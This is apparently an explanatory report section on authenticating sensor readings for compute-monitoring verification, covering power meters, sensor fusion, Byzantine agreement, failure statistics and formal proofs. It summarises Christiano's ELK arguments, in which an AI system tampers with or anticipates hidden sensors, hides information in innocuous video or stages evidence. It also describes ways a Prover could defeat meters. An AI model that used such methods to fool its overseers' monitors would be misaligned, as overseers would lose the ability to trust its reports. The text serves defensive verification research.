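*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) uses a challenge that doesn't need to be kept secret from the attacker, because the answer is hard to compute. The method is meant to show that nobody has changed a room or its contents since an inspector sealed it. It is mainly intended for nuclear warheads in storage, but the paper also mentions data centres.

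They put 20 small motorised aluminium mirrors and some empty steel drums in a steel container 6 metres long. A challenge is a set of 20 mirror angles. One antenna sends radio waves, which bounce off the mirrors, walls and drums. The response is the strength of the waves reaching a second antenna, measured at 100 frequencies. Each challenge takes about 0.4 seconds.

The inspector first visits the room, chooses random challenges and secretly records the responses. After leaving, she sends challenges from her list, using each only once, and compares the answers with the recorded ones. She can also send challenges whose answers she does not know. The Prover cannot distinguish these from the others and has to answer them as well. If she sent one recorded challenge a minute, a year's supply would take about 58 hours to record.

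Over four weeks, responses to the same challenge varied much less than responses to different challenges. Moving one drum by about a millimetre moved the response more than three standard deviations from normal, and moving it 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it. The method does not need tamper-resistant sensors or secret keys at the site, because the room's physical arrangement takes the place of a key.

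To remove something, a Prover would need another way to produce the answers. With eight distinguishable positions per mirror, there are at least 8²⁰ challenges, or about 10¹⁸, far too many to record. Tobisch and colleagues estimate that a full simulation of the radio waves would involve about a trillion unknowns, a thousand times more than the largest such simulations on supercomputers. The Prover would have only seconds to finish it. They also argue that building a replica room would be very hard, especially if the inspector added irregular objects such as crumpled foil, but they did not test this.

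Machine learning is a more realistic threat. The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict responses, using up to 1.28 million examples. The best, a neural network, could not fool the inspector when there were 16 or more mirrors. Extrapolating from its rate of improvement, they estimate that it would need about 3 million examples to succeed against 16 mirrors and about 11 million against 20. Collecting that many would take two weeks and eight weeks, respectively. An inspection that lasted for years would therefore need more mirrors or regular visits to change the room.

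Adding mirrors could help a great deal. The researchers' data suggest that the number of examples needed grows as a power of the number of mirrors. The two estimates imply a power of about 5.8, so 40 mirrors would require more than 50 times as much data as 20, or about eight years of continuous measurement. These figures are rough because both estimates are extrapolations and a better learning method might need fewer examples.

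The bigger obstacle in a data centre is that the room changes during normal operation. Fans turn, people walk past and technicians replace chips. Every authorised repair could make the inspector's recorded answers useless, and AI chips fail often. The method is better suited to a store of unused chips, or a sealed room that contains only the Verifier's equipment. Because it tests whether objects have moved, it also would not reveal that a chip in its proper place had started a forbidden training run.

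### A challenge for the power meter

A power meter is a passive sensor, so it has no signal of its own to switch off. The Verifier could instead attach a small electrical load to the server's end of the monitored cable and switch it on and off in a secret random pattern. This would automate the test in which an inspector turns on a known load during a visit.

Suppose the load draws 100 watts. If the meter is on the right cable, its readings should average 100 watts higher when the load is on. If someone has moved the meter to another cable, the difference should be zero. If the Prover has added a bypass that carries a fifth of the current around the probe, the difference should be 80 watts.

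The server's own power use makes this harder to measure. If it varies from second to second with a standard deviation of σ, and the load is on for half of n one-second readings, the standard error of the measured difference is

2σ / √n

With σ at 500 watts, 1,600 readings reduce the standard error to 25 watts, which is enough to reveal a meter on the wrong cable in less than half an hour. Detecting the bypass with the same confidence would take 40,000 readings, or about 11 hours. The formula holds only if successive readings vary independently. Real workloads vary in patterns, so the test would probably take longer.

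These loads would use 50 watts each on average, or 625 kilowatts for 12,500 servers. That is under 1% of the power of a data centre with 100,000 chips, and the Verifier could reduce the loads' power use by testing a few servers at a time.

The Prover could respond with a device that detects the load and adds the missing 20 watts to the probe's signal. Random timing offers little protection, because the meter averages its readings over a second and electronics can react much faster than that. The Verifier would have to place the load close to the probe and seal the cable between them, or use a meter that records much faster changes. The test also doesn't cover chips powered through a different cable.

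Even a perfect test of the cable would not detect a disguised workload, because the current would be real. Similarly, a security tag might still answer every radio challenge after someone had removed it from the vault's diamond.

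## Decide how many sensors are enough

With only one power meter, the Verifier has nothing to compare the reading with. Adding meters helps, but every method of combining their readings assumes a limit on how many can be wrong at once. Research on unreliable machines has established what those limits are.

### Combining readings that disagree

Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, treats each reading as an interval. If a power meter accurate to within 0.2 kilowatts shows 6.2, the interval is 6.0 to 6.4 kilowatts. If the meter is working, the true value is in that interval.

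Suppose n meters measure the same cable, each reports an interval, and at most f of them are wrong. Then at least n − f intervals contain the true value. Marzullo's method finds the lowest and highest points that lie in at least n − f intervals and returns everything between them. For example, suppose meter A reports 6.0–6.4 kilowatts, meter B 6.1–6.5 and meter C 4.8–5.2. If at most one meter is wrong, the method returns 6.1–6.4 kilowatts.

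| Most meters that could be wrong | Combined interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The assumption is false, since A and C cannot both be right |
| 1 | 6.1–6.4 | C is wrong, because its interval lies outside the result |
| 2 | 4.8–6.5 | Any of the three could be right |

The combined interval contains the true value as long as no more than f meters are wrong. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) confirmed this with a formal proof. But Rushby generally prefers a later method, by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the result. Marzullo's method lacks that property. If C reported 5.60–6.00, it would just touch A's interval, and the result would be 6.0–6.4. Lowering both ends of C's interval by 0.01 would change the result to 6.1–6.4. A Prover who controlled one meter could exploit such jumps,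 though only within the range of the honest readings.

The number of meters the Verifier needs for a usefully narrow result depends on how meters fail. To tolerate f failed meters, it needs f + 1 if a failed meter is always recognisable, because one working meter remains. When failed meters can report any value, it needs 2f + 1 if it can reject implausibly wide intervals, and 3f + 1 if it can't. For one failed meter, these totals are two, three and four.

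A case that erases the key when someone opens it is also useful because it turns a hidden fault into a recognisable one.

Marzullo also considers sensors that fail and then recover. The limit f must cover every sensor that fails while the Verifier is collecting one set of readings. A Prover who tampered with a different sensor every few seconds could exceed the limit while controlling only one at a time. The Verifier should therefore take the readings as close together as possible.

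If B and C both falsely report 4.8–5.2, the method returns 4.8–5.2 and identifies A, the only honest meter, as faulty.

### Agreeing on what a meter reported

Several computers may receive a meter's readings, perhaps one for the Prover, one for the Verifier and one for a third party. A faulty meter could send them different figures. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a commander sending orders to lieutenants, where the commander or any lieutenant may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave.

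Three participants cannot solve this if one is a traitor and the messages are unsigned. Suppose a meter reports 6.2 kilowatts to the Verifier's computer, but the Prover's computer reports that it received 4.1 from the same meter. The Verifier cannot tell whether the meter sent two different figures or the Prover's computer is reporting a false one.

A third computer solves the problem. Each computer sends the figure it received to the other two, then takes the majority of its three figures. In general, tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 participants, counting the meter. In Lamport and colleagues' procedure, four participants exchange 9 messages to tolerate one traitor, and seven exchange 156 to tolerate two.

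Signatures remove this limit on the number of traitors. The Prover's computer can no longer invent a figure of 4.1, because it can't produce the meter's signature. If the meter signed both figures, the two messages prove that it is faulty. In a data centre, the recipients must still be able to tell when a message is missing, and the honest participants need a connection that doesn't run entirely through dishonest ones. If the Prover operates the only network, it can still block the readings.

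A sensor can misreport the world even if its signature prevents relays from altering the report. For example, a meter on the wrong cable can sign a reading of 4.1 kilowatts and send it to everyone, who will then agree on a false figure. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may provide meaningless values, and recommend several separate devices when the input is important. Wiring every computer directly to one meter isn't a substitute, because a faulty meter could send a borderline signal that some computers read as 0 and others as 1.

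### Why half the sensors is the limit

A Verifier who knows how the monitored system behaves can also check readings against one another over time. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe such a system with two equations:

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is a list of numbers describing the system's state, such as its temperatures, and A determines how the state changes. The sensors report y. C determines what they would report if nobody interfered, and e is what the attacker adds, which is always zero for an honest sensor and can be any number for an attacked one. The same sensors are attacked throughout, but the Verifier doesn't know which ones.

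Suppose only four sensors would ever give different readings in two possible states. An attacker who controls two of the four can make them report what they would in the other state. The Verifier then sees two sensors supporting each state and can't tell which pair is false. To recover the state despite q attacked sensors, the Verifier therefore needs, for every pair of possible states, more than 2q sensors whose readings would differ between them. With p sensors in total, q must be less than p/2.

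Observing for longer doesn't raise this limit. Almost all systems of this form reach it, meaning that exceptions have probability zero when A and C are chosen at random. Such a system can tolerate two attacks with five sensors, and adding a sixth doesn't increase that number.

Data centres are not random systems, however, and their security depends on how many sensors respond to the same event, not on the total number. Suppose 12,500 servers each have one meter. If one server draws more power, only its own meter changes, so the Prover needs to falsify only that meter. By Fawzi and colleagues' test, the 12,500 meters cannot tolerate an attack on even one meter.

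Meters shared by several servers can provide a check without adding another meter to each server. Suppose ten servers in a row each have a meter, and two more meters measure the cable that supplies the row. If one server's meter reads low, both row meters show a higher total than the sum of the server meters. If one row meter reads low, the other still matches that sum. The Verifier can therefore recover the row's total power despite one false meter. It may not know which server's reading was false, but the total may be enough for compute accounting.

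The best method for identifying false sensors looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the data, but it can become impractically slow as sensors are added. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead. When several meters measure one cable at the same moment, this amounts to taking the median of their readings. Their limits also assume exact readings and a correct model of the system. Real meters are noisy, so small falsifications can go undetected.

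### Failures with a shared cause

These limits don't give the probability that too many sensors will fail. Suppose each meter has a 5% chance of failing in a given month, and the Verifier accepts the majority reading. Suppose also that 10% of failures are common-cause failures, in which a single problem, such as a bad firmware update, disables every meter at once.

The shared cause then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and each meter has a 0.045 chance of failing separately. The probability that at least two of three meters fail is

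0.005 + 0.995 × (3 × 0.045² × 0.955 + 0.045³) ≈ 0.011

| Meters | Probability of a failed majority if all failures are independent | Probability if 10% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.0109 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0058 |
| 7 | 0.0002 | 0.0051 |

With shared failures, no number of meters brings the probability below 0.005. Going from three meters to five still nearly halves it, but going from five to seven barely lowers it. After that, the Verifier would do better to make shared failures less likely, for instance by never updating all the meters on the same day.

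A majority of sensors can fail together, as happened on an Airbus A321 in 2014. While the aircraft was climbing, two of its three angle-of-attack probes, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing, became blocked. According to *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a directive from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, this activated a system that protects against stalling. The aircraft pitched down. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, an account of the incident, reports that a flight computer then rejected the data from the third probe, the only one still working, because the other two outvoted it. The crew regained control by switching off one of the units that processed the probes' data, which disabled the protection.

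An Airbus A320 had crashed off the French coast in 2008 after a similar failure. *Information Sheet I* from BEA, the French accident investigator, records that two angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving in level flight and did not move again. Unaware of this, the crew lost control while testing the stall protection, and all seven people on board died. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report, rinsing water had entered at least two of the three sensors and frozen. The two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to a case study by Albright, so they appeared to confirm each other.

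The common cause in 2008 was the way someone had washed the aircraft. Reliability figures for individual sensors would not have revealed it. A designer of a monitoring system should therefore ask what all the meters have in common, including the people who maintain them.

### Attackers choose what fails

The 10% figure describes accidental failures. If the meters fail independently, the chance that a particular pair fails by accident in the same month is 0.0025, but we can't infer from this whether someone can disable both on purpose. An attacker who can defeat two meters will choose two on the same server, at a time when their readings matter. For this reason, Fawzi and colleagues avoid probabilities and assume only a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls.

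The Verifier has to justify that limit by estimating what an attack would cost. Some costs recur with every meter, such as the labor to open its case, while others arise only once, such as the research to find a flaw in its design. In the earlier example, a Prover had to defeat the meters on 625 servers to hide 5,000 chips. The table compares two invented sets of costs. In one, every meter costs $50,000 to defeat. In the other, the Prover spends $20 million to find a flaw in a design, and then $1,000 on each meter of that design.

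| Meters on each server | Rule | Cost at $50,000 per meter | Cost at $20 million per design plus $1,000 per meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Accept the reading | $31 million | $21 million |
| Three of the same design | Accept the majority | $63 million | $21 million |
| Three of different designs | Accept the majority | $63 million | $41 million |
| Three of different designs | Investigate any disagreement | $94 million | $62 million |

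If most of the cost of cheating is shared across meters, using three identical ones raises the total by only about 3%. Using different designs roughly doubles it, because the Prover has to find two flaws. Even then, cheating costs much less than the $150 million price of 5,000 extra H100s, so the Verifier couldn't rely on meters alone to make cheating unprofitable.

Investigating every disagreement forces the Prover to defeat all three meters, but it also causes more false alarms. With the failure rates above, the three meters would disagree on about 13% of servers each month, or roughly 1,600 of the 12,500, so the rule is practical only with much more reliable meters. A majority vote suits an aircraft, which has to keep flying when a sensor fails. A Verifier can usually wait a few days to find out why two meters disagree, so it has less reason to accept a majority.

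Sensors that use different physical principles have less in common than meters from different manufacturers. Marzullo's method can combine their readings if each one gives an interval for the same quantity. For example, he suggests estimating temperature from a pressure gauge. In a data centre, the Verifier could estimate a server's power from its cooling water. If 0.1 kilograms of water flows through the server each second and leaves 14.8 degrees warmer, it carries away about 6.2 kilowatts. An error of half a degree would change the estimate by only 0.2 kilowatts.

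A Prover that routed current around the probe would also have to falsify the flow or temperature readings, or remove the heat another way. But training disguised as inference would still pass, because it also produces real heat. Different sensors may also send their readings through the same computer, in which case an attack on that computer defeats them all.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that targeted Siemens industrial control systems, is the best-known example of falsified readings in an industrial plant. At the Natanz uranium-enrichment plant in Iran, it recorded normal readings and played them back to the operators while it altered the speed of the centrifuges. More gauges on the same controllers would have helped little, because the malware could have replaced their readings too. Only a gauge that bypassed the controllers, or signed fresh readings before sending them to the controllers,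 would have counted as a separate source.

### Extra sensors in the vault

Extra meters make cheating harder for a human Prover. It is less clear how much they would hinder the AI system in the vault, which may find methods that people don't understand.

Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, a model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. A good reporter would translate what the predictor represents about the diamond, while a bad one would answer with what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both would score perfectly whenever the people judging the answers were right, so training might produce either.

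One proposed remedy is to train the predictor on only one set of cameras, but also show people readings from a second, held-out set before they judge the reporter's answers. If the AI system has fooled only the first set, the second might expose it. Christiano replies in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* that the bad reporter could learn to predict both sets, and then what a person would conclude from all the cameras. This need not be much harder than predicting one set. The AI system might notice the additional sensors, or infer where they are from what the operators have done before. Even without being certain, it can allow for a sensor wherever one seems likely.

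Operators could also install sensors chosen at random and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They could then ask the model what a sensor they never installed, such as a microphone behind the pedestal, would have recorded. But all the training examples would come from real sensors, so given a description of one that doesn't exist, the model might infer that something odd had happened to its data. Its answer could then be useless.

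Even a sensible answer might not help, because the AI system might look for sensors and tamper with each one it finds. It would then have tampered with the microphone too, so the correct prediction would be a false recording. In Christiano's most extreme example, tiny machines replace the objects in the room with imitations that respond convincingly to almost any test. If someone broke an egg, the machines would produce the cracking sound and the yolk.

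The operators could instead investigate afterwards, perhaps by asking another AI system to design an experiment that would reveal a deception, such as building an X-ray machine to check whether the diamond is there. But the first system may have tampered with the machinery that runs the experiment or the instruments that record the result. The operators might also try using the sensors the first system itself depends on, since it seems to need accurate information. Christiano replies that the system could hide that information in a video that looks harmless to people.

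An AI system could also design an experiment that creates the evidence it is supposed to find. One response is to treat a state as suspicious only if a short series of actions exposes a problem. This assumes that revealing old tampering is quicker than staging new tampering. Christiano gives an example in which 200 steps of tampering take 10 steps to reveal, but 1,100 steps of tampering take 100 steps to reveal. The most thorough deception would then be the hardest to expose, and could look safer than an untouched vault.

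Christiano claims that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how probable they are. He looks for any case in which a proposal fails and leaves its supporters to rule that case out. This standard is reasonable for a guarantee against an AI system of unknown ability, but it is too strict for deciding whether to buy a second camera, because a sensor that would expose most attempts is still useful.

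John Maxwell, who had made one of the proposals, replied that the operators control the data the AI system learns from. If all of that data predates the new sensors, and the operators remove any record of their own habits, the system is unlikely to learn to fool those sensors. He also suggested a way to remove the system's incentive to fool them. The operators would train a judging model to rely on the new sensors whenever the old and new sensors disagree. While training the system that operates the vault, they would feed the judging model a fixed, uneventful recording in place of the new sensors' readings, so the system would gain nothing by fooling the new sensors.

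This is a good reply to the claim that a system will learn where particular sensors are. As the later discussion brought out, it is weaker against a system with broad knowledge of human civilisation, which will know that people can build microphones even if the operators have removed every mention of theirs. A system may also fool a sensor without trying. A screen that blocks one camera may also block a held-out camera beside it. Held-out sensors therefore need to measure something different from the other sensors, as the Verifier's extra meters do.

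Held-out sensors also become less informative each time the designers respond to them. Suppose a team keeps redesigning a system, but every version still tampers and has a 10% chance of fooling the held-out sensors. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 65%. The team might then deploy that version, believing it had solved the problem. A pass on the first attempt is better evidence than a pass on the tenth, unless the team has kept another set of sensors in reserve.

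Another participant asked whether people could keep adding sensors after the event, as long as nobody had corrupted their judgement, until fooling every sensor might be no worse than being honest. The reply was that Christiano and colleagues hope for something close to this, but it still depends on some sensors being reliable from the start, because someone has to know that real people are deliberating about what to do next and not just appearing to on camera.

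Adding sensors later also works better for some questions than for others. An instrument installed next week can still detect that the diamond is gone, provided nobody has interfered with the instrument, but a new power meter can't measure last month's current. The Verifier therefore has to install its reserve meters before the period it wants to check. The meters could sign and store their readings from the first day, and after the period ends the Verifier could choose at random which of them to compare with the main meters.

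## Find out what is still taken on trust

Majority voting works only if most sensors report correctly. Seals depend on the people who inspect them, and attestation depends on the chip's manufacturer. Each defence relies on something it cannot check, so some critics argue that the case for authenticated readings is circular.

### The circularity objection

The argument has four steps.

1. A reading is evidence of what happened only if the channel from the event to the person judging it was intact.
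2. The Verifier's reasons for thinking that the channel was intact are also observations, such as an unbroken seal or a correct attestation.
3. An adversary who can reach the channel may be able to reach whatever produces those observations too.
4. The readings are therefore evidence of good behaviour only if the Verifier has some other reason to believe that the adversary has not reached them.

The conclusion is right, but it leaves open whether the Verifier has such a reason. That depends mostly on step 3. A bribed technician who can reroute a cable usually can't alter an inspector's notes in another country, but the AI system in the vault might be able to alter everything its operators see. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a set of proposals for the vault problem, says that nobody can handle this extreme case even in principle, because any solution needs some real sensor readings.

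People who call the argument circular may have different complaints in mind. One is about the word "tamper-proof". Suppose someone says that the diamond is safe because the footage shows it, and that the footage is genuine because the camera is tamper-proof. Calling the camera tamper-proof already assumes the conclusion. The remedy is to replace the word with a claim that could be false, for instance that copying the key from this case would cost at least $240,000. The Verifier can then pay people to try. Johnston and Warner (2020) explain in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* why such tests are needed. In their professional work assessing security devices, they frequently found measures, including in nuclear safeguards, that looked protective but did little to stop a malicious adversary.

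Another complaint is that no source can establish its own reliability. Philosophers call this problem epistemic circularity, and William Alston wrote about it in 1986. The philosopher Barnett discusses an example that Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000. Roxanne can learn how much fuel is in her car only from the gauge. Each day she reads the gauge, believes it, and notes that its reading matches the amount of fuel in the tank. After ten days she concludes from this flawless record that the gauge is reliable, but the record would have been flawless whatever the gauge showed.

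Briesen (2013), in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, defines this kind of circular reasoning as an argument with a premise that presupposes the conclusion. A Verifier would make Roxanne's mistake if it took a year of unremarkable readings as proof that a meter worked. Barnett goes further, arguing that it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything, including the fuel level, and not only about its own reliability. But Roxanne could check the gauge with a dipstick, as Briesen points out, and a Verifier could check a power meter by switching on a known electrical load. The objection therefore rules out treating a sensor's own readings as proof that it works, but still allows independent checks.

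The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can certify a device against an attacker more capable than its testers, because a test finds only the weaknesses that the testers know to look for. A Verifier checking a company can hire people about as skilled as the company's engineers, but may be unable to find testers who match a future AI system. Some defences depend less on the attacker's skill. For example, the location checks based on response times rely on the speed of light, which no attacker can exceed, but someone still has to make sure that the right device is answering.

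### Making tampering harder than the task

In the Alignment Research Center essay *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano treats better sensors as a fallback and prefers to look inside the predictor. Footage of a safe diamond and footage from a tampered camera may look identical, but the predictor should predict them in different ways. If people can detect that difference, they can reject the tampering.

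Christiano uses the Fermat test, an old test for prime numbers, to show how this could fail. To test a number n, it picks a random smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few composite numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Mathematicians now have tests that tell these numbers from primes, but for many years they had only tests like Fermat's. A predictor might similarly have a test for good outcomes that tampering also passes, and no way to tell the two apart. Christiano gives about a 20% chance that a general theorem rules this out and is strong enough to prevent sensor tampering.

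If no such theorem exists, one alternative is to make tampering harder than the task itself, so that a search for good-looking footage finds honest plans first. Christiano gives several reasons to think this could work. Operators could install many redundant sensors and have specialists try to defeat them. Other AI systems could help, so defenders wouldn't have to match the attacker with human ability alone. People would only have to decide whether a particular record of actions and observations might involve tampering, and they could reject anything that looked avoidably strange. The sensors therefore wouldn't have to establish by themselves whether an AI system had rebelled. Finally, many frightening plans involve building another agent to do the tampering, and close supervision might detect that step.

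In a discussion of the essay, a reader proposed putting a light-powered security tag inside the diamond. The tag would hold a cryptographic secret. A laser pointed into the room would send it challenges, and a high-speed camera would record its answers, which would prove that the tag has the secret without revealing it (a zero-knowledge proof). To fake the footage, the AI system would have to extract the secret, replace the diamond with a copy containing the tag, or route the laser signals to and from the tag through its own equipment. It would have to do this between two frames. The reader acknowledged that none of these was physically impossible, and was unsure whether the idea would extend much beyond a diamond in a vault.

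Christiano replied that if safety came down to making sensors secure, cryptography would be a relevant tool, especially hardware that destroys its secret when it detects trouble. He thought it quite plausible that such sensors could resist even vastly superhuman attackers, but he considered the tagging step the weak point. Although cryptography helps greatly against a system that intercepts signals on their way into a data centre, the hardware still needs sensors that detect trouble in time for it to destroy the secret. He added that nobody could rely on the approach in the worst case, and that he would like a solution to alignment that didn't depend entirely on anything like it.

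With the tag, the camera no longer has to be trustworthy by itself, because forged footage would lack the right answers. Christiano's reply points out that the operators do have to trust that the tag is still attached to the diamond and that its sensors would detect someone removing it. shemetz, a self-described newcomer to the field, made a related proposal for a vault sensor secured with public-key cryptography and trusted timestamps.

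The time between frames is also a weaker limit than it seems. At 1,000 frames a second, the gap is one millisecond, in which light travels about 300 kilometres. Nobody could dismantle a diamond in that time, but a relay already in place could send a challenge to a tag 100 kilometres away and return the answer. To show that the tag is within 15 metres, the operators would have to time its answers to within about 100 nanoseconds, including any delay inside the tag.

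Christiano's essay gives two reasons to worry about the whole approach. First, a predictor may learn an unhelpful meaning of "sensor reading". If it learns that the term means whatever ends up in a data set in some data centre, a successful takeover could replace the data after every real sensor had worked correctly. Second, the most capable AI systems might still be ones that would tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power would stop them. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset that balance.

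Perhaps the sensors need only be too hard to fool by accident. A plan that fooled them would then have to come from a process aiming to do so, and operators might be able to detect that aim even if the predictor could not distinguish honest success from tampering. This is a lower standard for the hardware, but Christiano expects detecting the aim to be the harder step. A system might propose successful plans without distinguishing honest ones from tampering, just as a predictor might predict success without making that distinction.

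### Proofs about hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to replace tests with mathematical proofs. No AI system, however capable, can prove a falsehood. An untrusted system could therefore find the proof, and people would have to trust only the statement being proved and the program that checks the proof. One checker has about 300 lines of code.

The same approach could apply to tamper-responding hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a device with sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure. A formal contract would specify when it must warn other devices and when it must erase its keys. Ideally, someone would prove that the device detects every physically possible attack. They list this proof and proving that sensors are accurate as separate problems for future research. Sensor accuracy matters here because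 a proof that the device erases its keys when a sensor detects an intruder is of little use if the sensor misses the intruder.

A proof also covers only a model of the device. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if there is no proof that a computer is safe, there must be some way to violate its safety, because a computer has a finite number of states. That is true of a complete finite model, but an attacker works on the physical device. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that hides an extra capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor. Omohundro has also pointed to Rowhammer, in which certain patterns of memory access change the contents of neighbouring rows. A proof that treated memory as a perfect store of ones and zeros would not cover either attack.

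For this reason, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs move the problem without solving it. Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend the time directly examining what could go wrong. He maintains a popular tool for testing software and still supports formal verification as part of a wider set of methods.

Andrew Dickson, another critic, points out that engineers used formal methods to check the design of the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software, but the result did not cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. He also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. To find out, they would have to inspect its circuits for backdoors and manufacturing defects. Those inspections are observations, so step 2 of the circularity objection applies to them too.

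Omohundro replies that engineers can design systems to make proofs about them feasible, and that physicists already understand the laws governing everyday hardware. He accepts that every security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers, which for the most critical devices would be any attacker that obeys the laws of physics. His critics are most convincing about larger ambitions, such as proving that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make anything harmful to people. A small meter that erases a key is a much easier case. A proof could rule out many design errors, leaving the Verifier less to take on trust, but Dickson's question about whether the device matches the design applies to the meter too.

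The two sides have a bet that tests part of their disagreement. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, suggested designing a mechanical lock and proving that nobody could pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against this, and a supporter of the approach accepted, staking $1,000 against his $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has verified such a design and made at least three locks from it by the end of 2026. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether experts can pick the locks by the end of 2027. The supporter needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even, and later put the chance below 10% because no relevant project had started. The lack of a project is evidence of slow progress, but not that such a lock is impossible.

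### Trusting fewer things

Every technique for authenticating readings leaves the Verifier with something to trust, but it may make that something small enough to examine thoroughly. ProvCam, for example, needed about 68,000 lines of trusted software, compared with roughly 680,000 for the best existing designs. A passive optical splitter goes further, because it copies the light in a fibre without running any software.

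The value of such a reduction depends on how far it goes. Suppose trusted software contains an average of one exploitable flaw per 10,000 lines, and flaws occur independently.

| Trusted software | Expected flaws | Chance of having no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 680,000 lines | 68 | Practically zero |
| 68,000 lines | 6.8 | 0.1% |
| 300 lines | 0.03 | 97% |

An attacker needs only one flaw, so in this example cutting the software by nine-tenths hardly improves the chance of being safe, while cutting it to 300 lines makes it very likely to be safe. The flaw rate is invented, and it would be lower for smaller programs because they are easier to check. A designer who claims to have reduced the trusted computing base should say whether the remainder is small enough for someone to examine completely. Even a 300-line checker runs on a processor that somebody has to trust.

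### Inspecting the device before the adversary has access

The Verifier can break the circle by making some of its observations before the adversary can interfere. It can take a meter apart in its own laboratory, record the public key and photograph the seals. Later, it only has to establish that nothing has changed, which is easier than establishing from scratch that the device is sound. The Verifier needs to keep the records where the adversary cannot reach them.

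In arms control, this order is hard to maintain because both sides want to examine the equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) distinguishes authentication, which gives the inspector confidence in a measuring system, from certification, which gives the host confidence in it. Authentication here covers the whole device, not only a signature. The host wants to know that the system won't endanger a nuclear weapon or leak secrets. The host's examination may be intrusive, and the inspector may not be present, so it is a prime opportunity for tampering. A Prover worried about espionage would want similar access to a meter.

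Random selection could reduce this conflict. The Verifier might bring 20 identical meters and let the Prover choose ten to dismantle and keep. The other ten would go into the data centre unopened. If the Verifier had hidden a transmitter in one meter, the Prover would have a 50% chance of choosing it. With transmitters in five of the 20, the chance of choosing at least one would be about 98%. The Prover might still fail to recognise a transmitter after dismantling the meter.

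The Verifier can also repeat part of its examination after the host has had access. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, propose a challenge-response test that checks several components of a measuring system at once. Fuzz testing means giving a system many random or unusual inputs. Differential fuzz testing also compares the outputs with those of a reference. An unexpected difference may reveal a change that nobody thought to look for, but the test could miss a change that affects only inputs the tester never tries.

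Early inspection addresses the worry about access well, but it is less effective against an attacker whose ability grows. A device that passes inspection in 2026 may contain a weakness that nobody recognises until an AI system finds it in 2030. Re-examining the old photographs would not reveal that weakness, because nobody would have changed the device.

### Rivals who check the same device

A Prover and a Verifier who distrust each other can both contribute to the monitoring system. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes such a scheme, which Sandia National Laboratories had developed over nearly two decades. Simmons assumed that both the host and the monitor might cheat. His solution links two or more private authentication channels, so each participant has to trust only the part it contributed.

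For example, the Verifier and the Prover might each supply a module that adds an authentication code to the same power meter reading. According to Simmons's abstract, a forgery would escape detection only if all the parties cooperated, and no party could undermine the others' confidence in the data alone. No data would have to be kept secret from anyone, and a third party could check whether the record was authentic.

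That last property matters in a dispute, because if the two sides shared one secret key, either could forge a reading. Public-key signatures avoid this, and *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, from Sandia, recommends them where many countries monitor together. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* also recommends authenticating the commands sent to monitoring stations. Otherwise, someone could give a genuine station a false instruction, and the station would sign whatever it then measured.

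Simmons's scheme solves a limited problem well. He assumes that the data acquisition system exists and that the only ways to deceive are to forge, change or resend the data. The scheme doesn't address a false signal, a staged scene or a meter on the wrong cable. He shows that two parties can share data without trusting each other, if the sensor has measured what it was supposed to measure. Step 1 of the circularity objection is about the whole channel, including that sensor.

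Rivalry between the Prover and the Verifier can help protect the sensor too, because each gains by exposing the other's tampering. But neither has a reason to report a flaw that it hopes to exploit. And if the adversary is an AI system, both sides may depend on the same source of error. For instance, if they used the same AI system to write their modules' software, the two authentication codes might no longer be independent.

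### Sensors that guard themselves

Some sensors would record an attack on themselves. A seismometer at the bottom of a borehole would detect the vibrations of anyone drilling down to it, and the station could send a signed record of the drilling before the drill arrived. Sandia National Laboratories lists seismic stations for a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests among its contributions to verification, along with "downhole encryption" to authenticate data, which puts the cryptography in the borehole.

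This differs from Roxanne's reasoning because the seismometer, while still intact, records the attack. If the signals keep arriving and show no drilling, the Verifier has evidence that nobody has reached the sensor by that route. But the argument assumes the sensor was sound when it was buried, so the Verifier still needs the earlier inspection.

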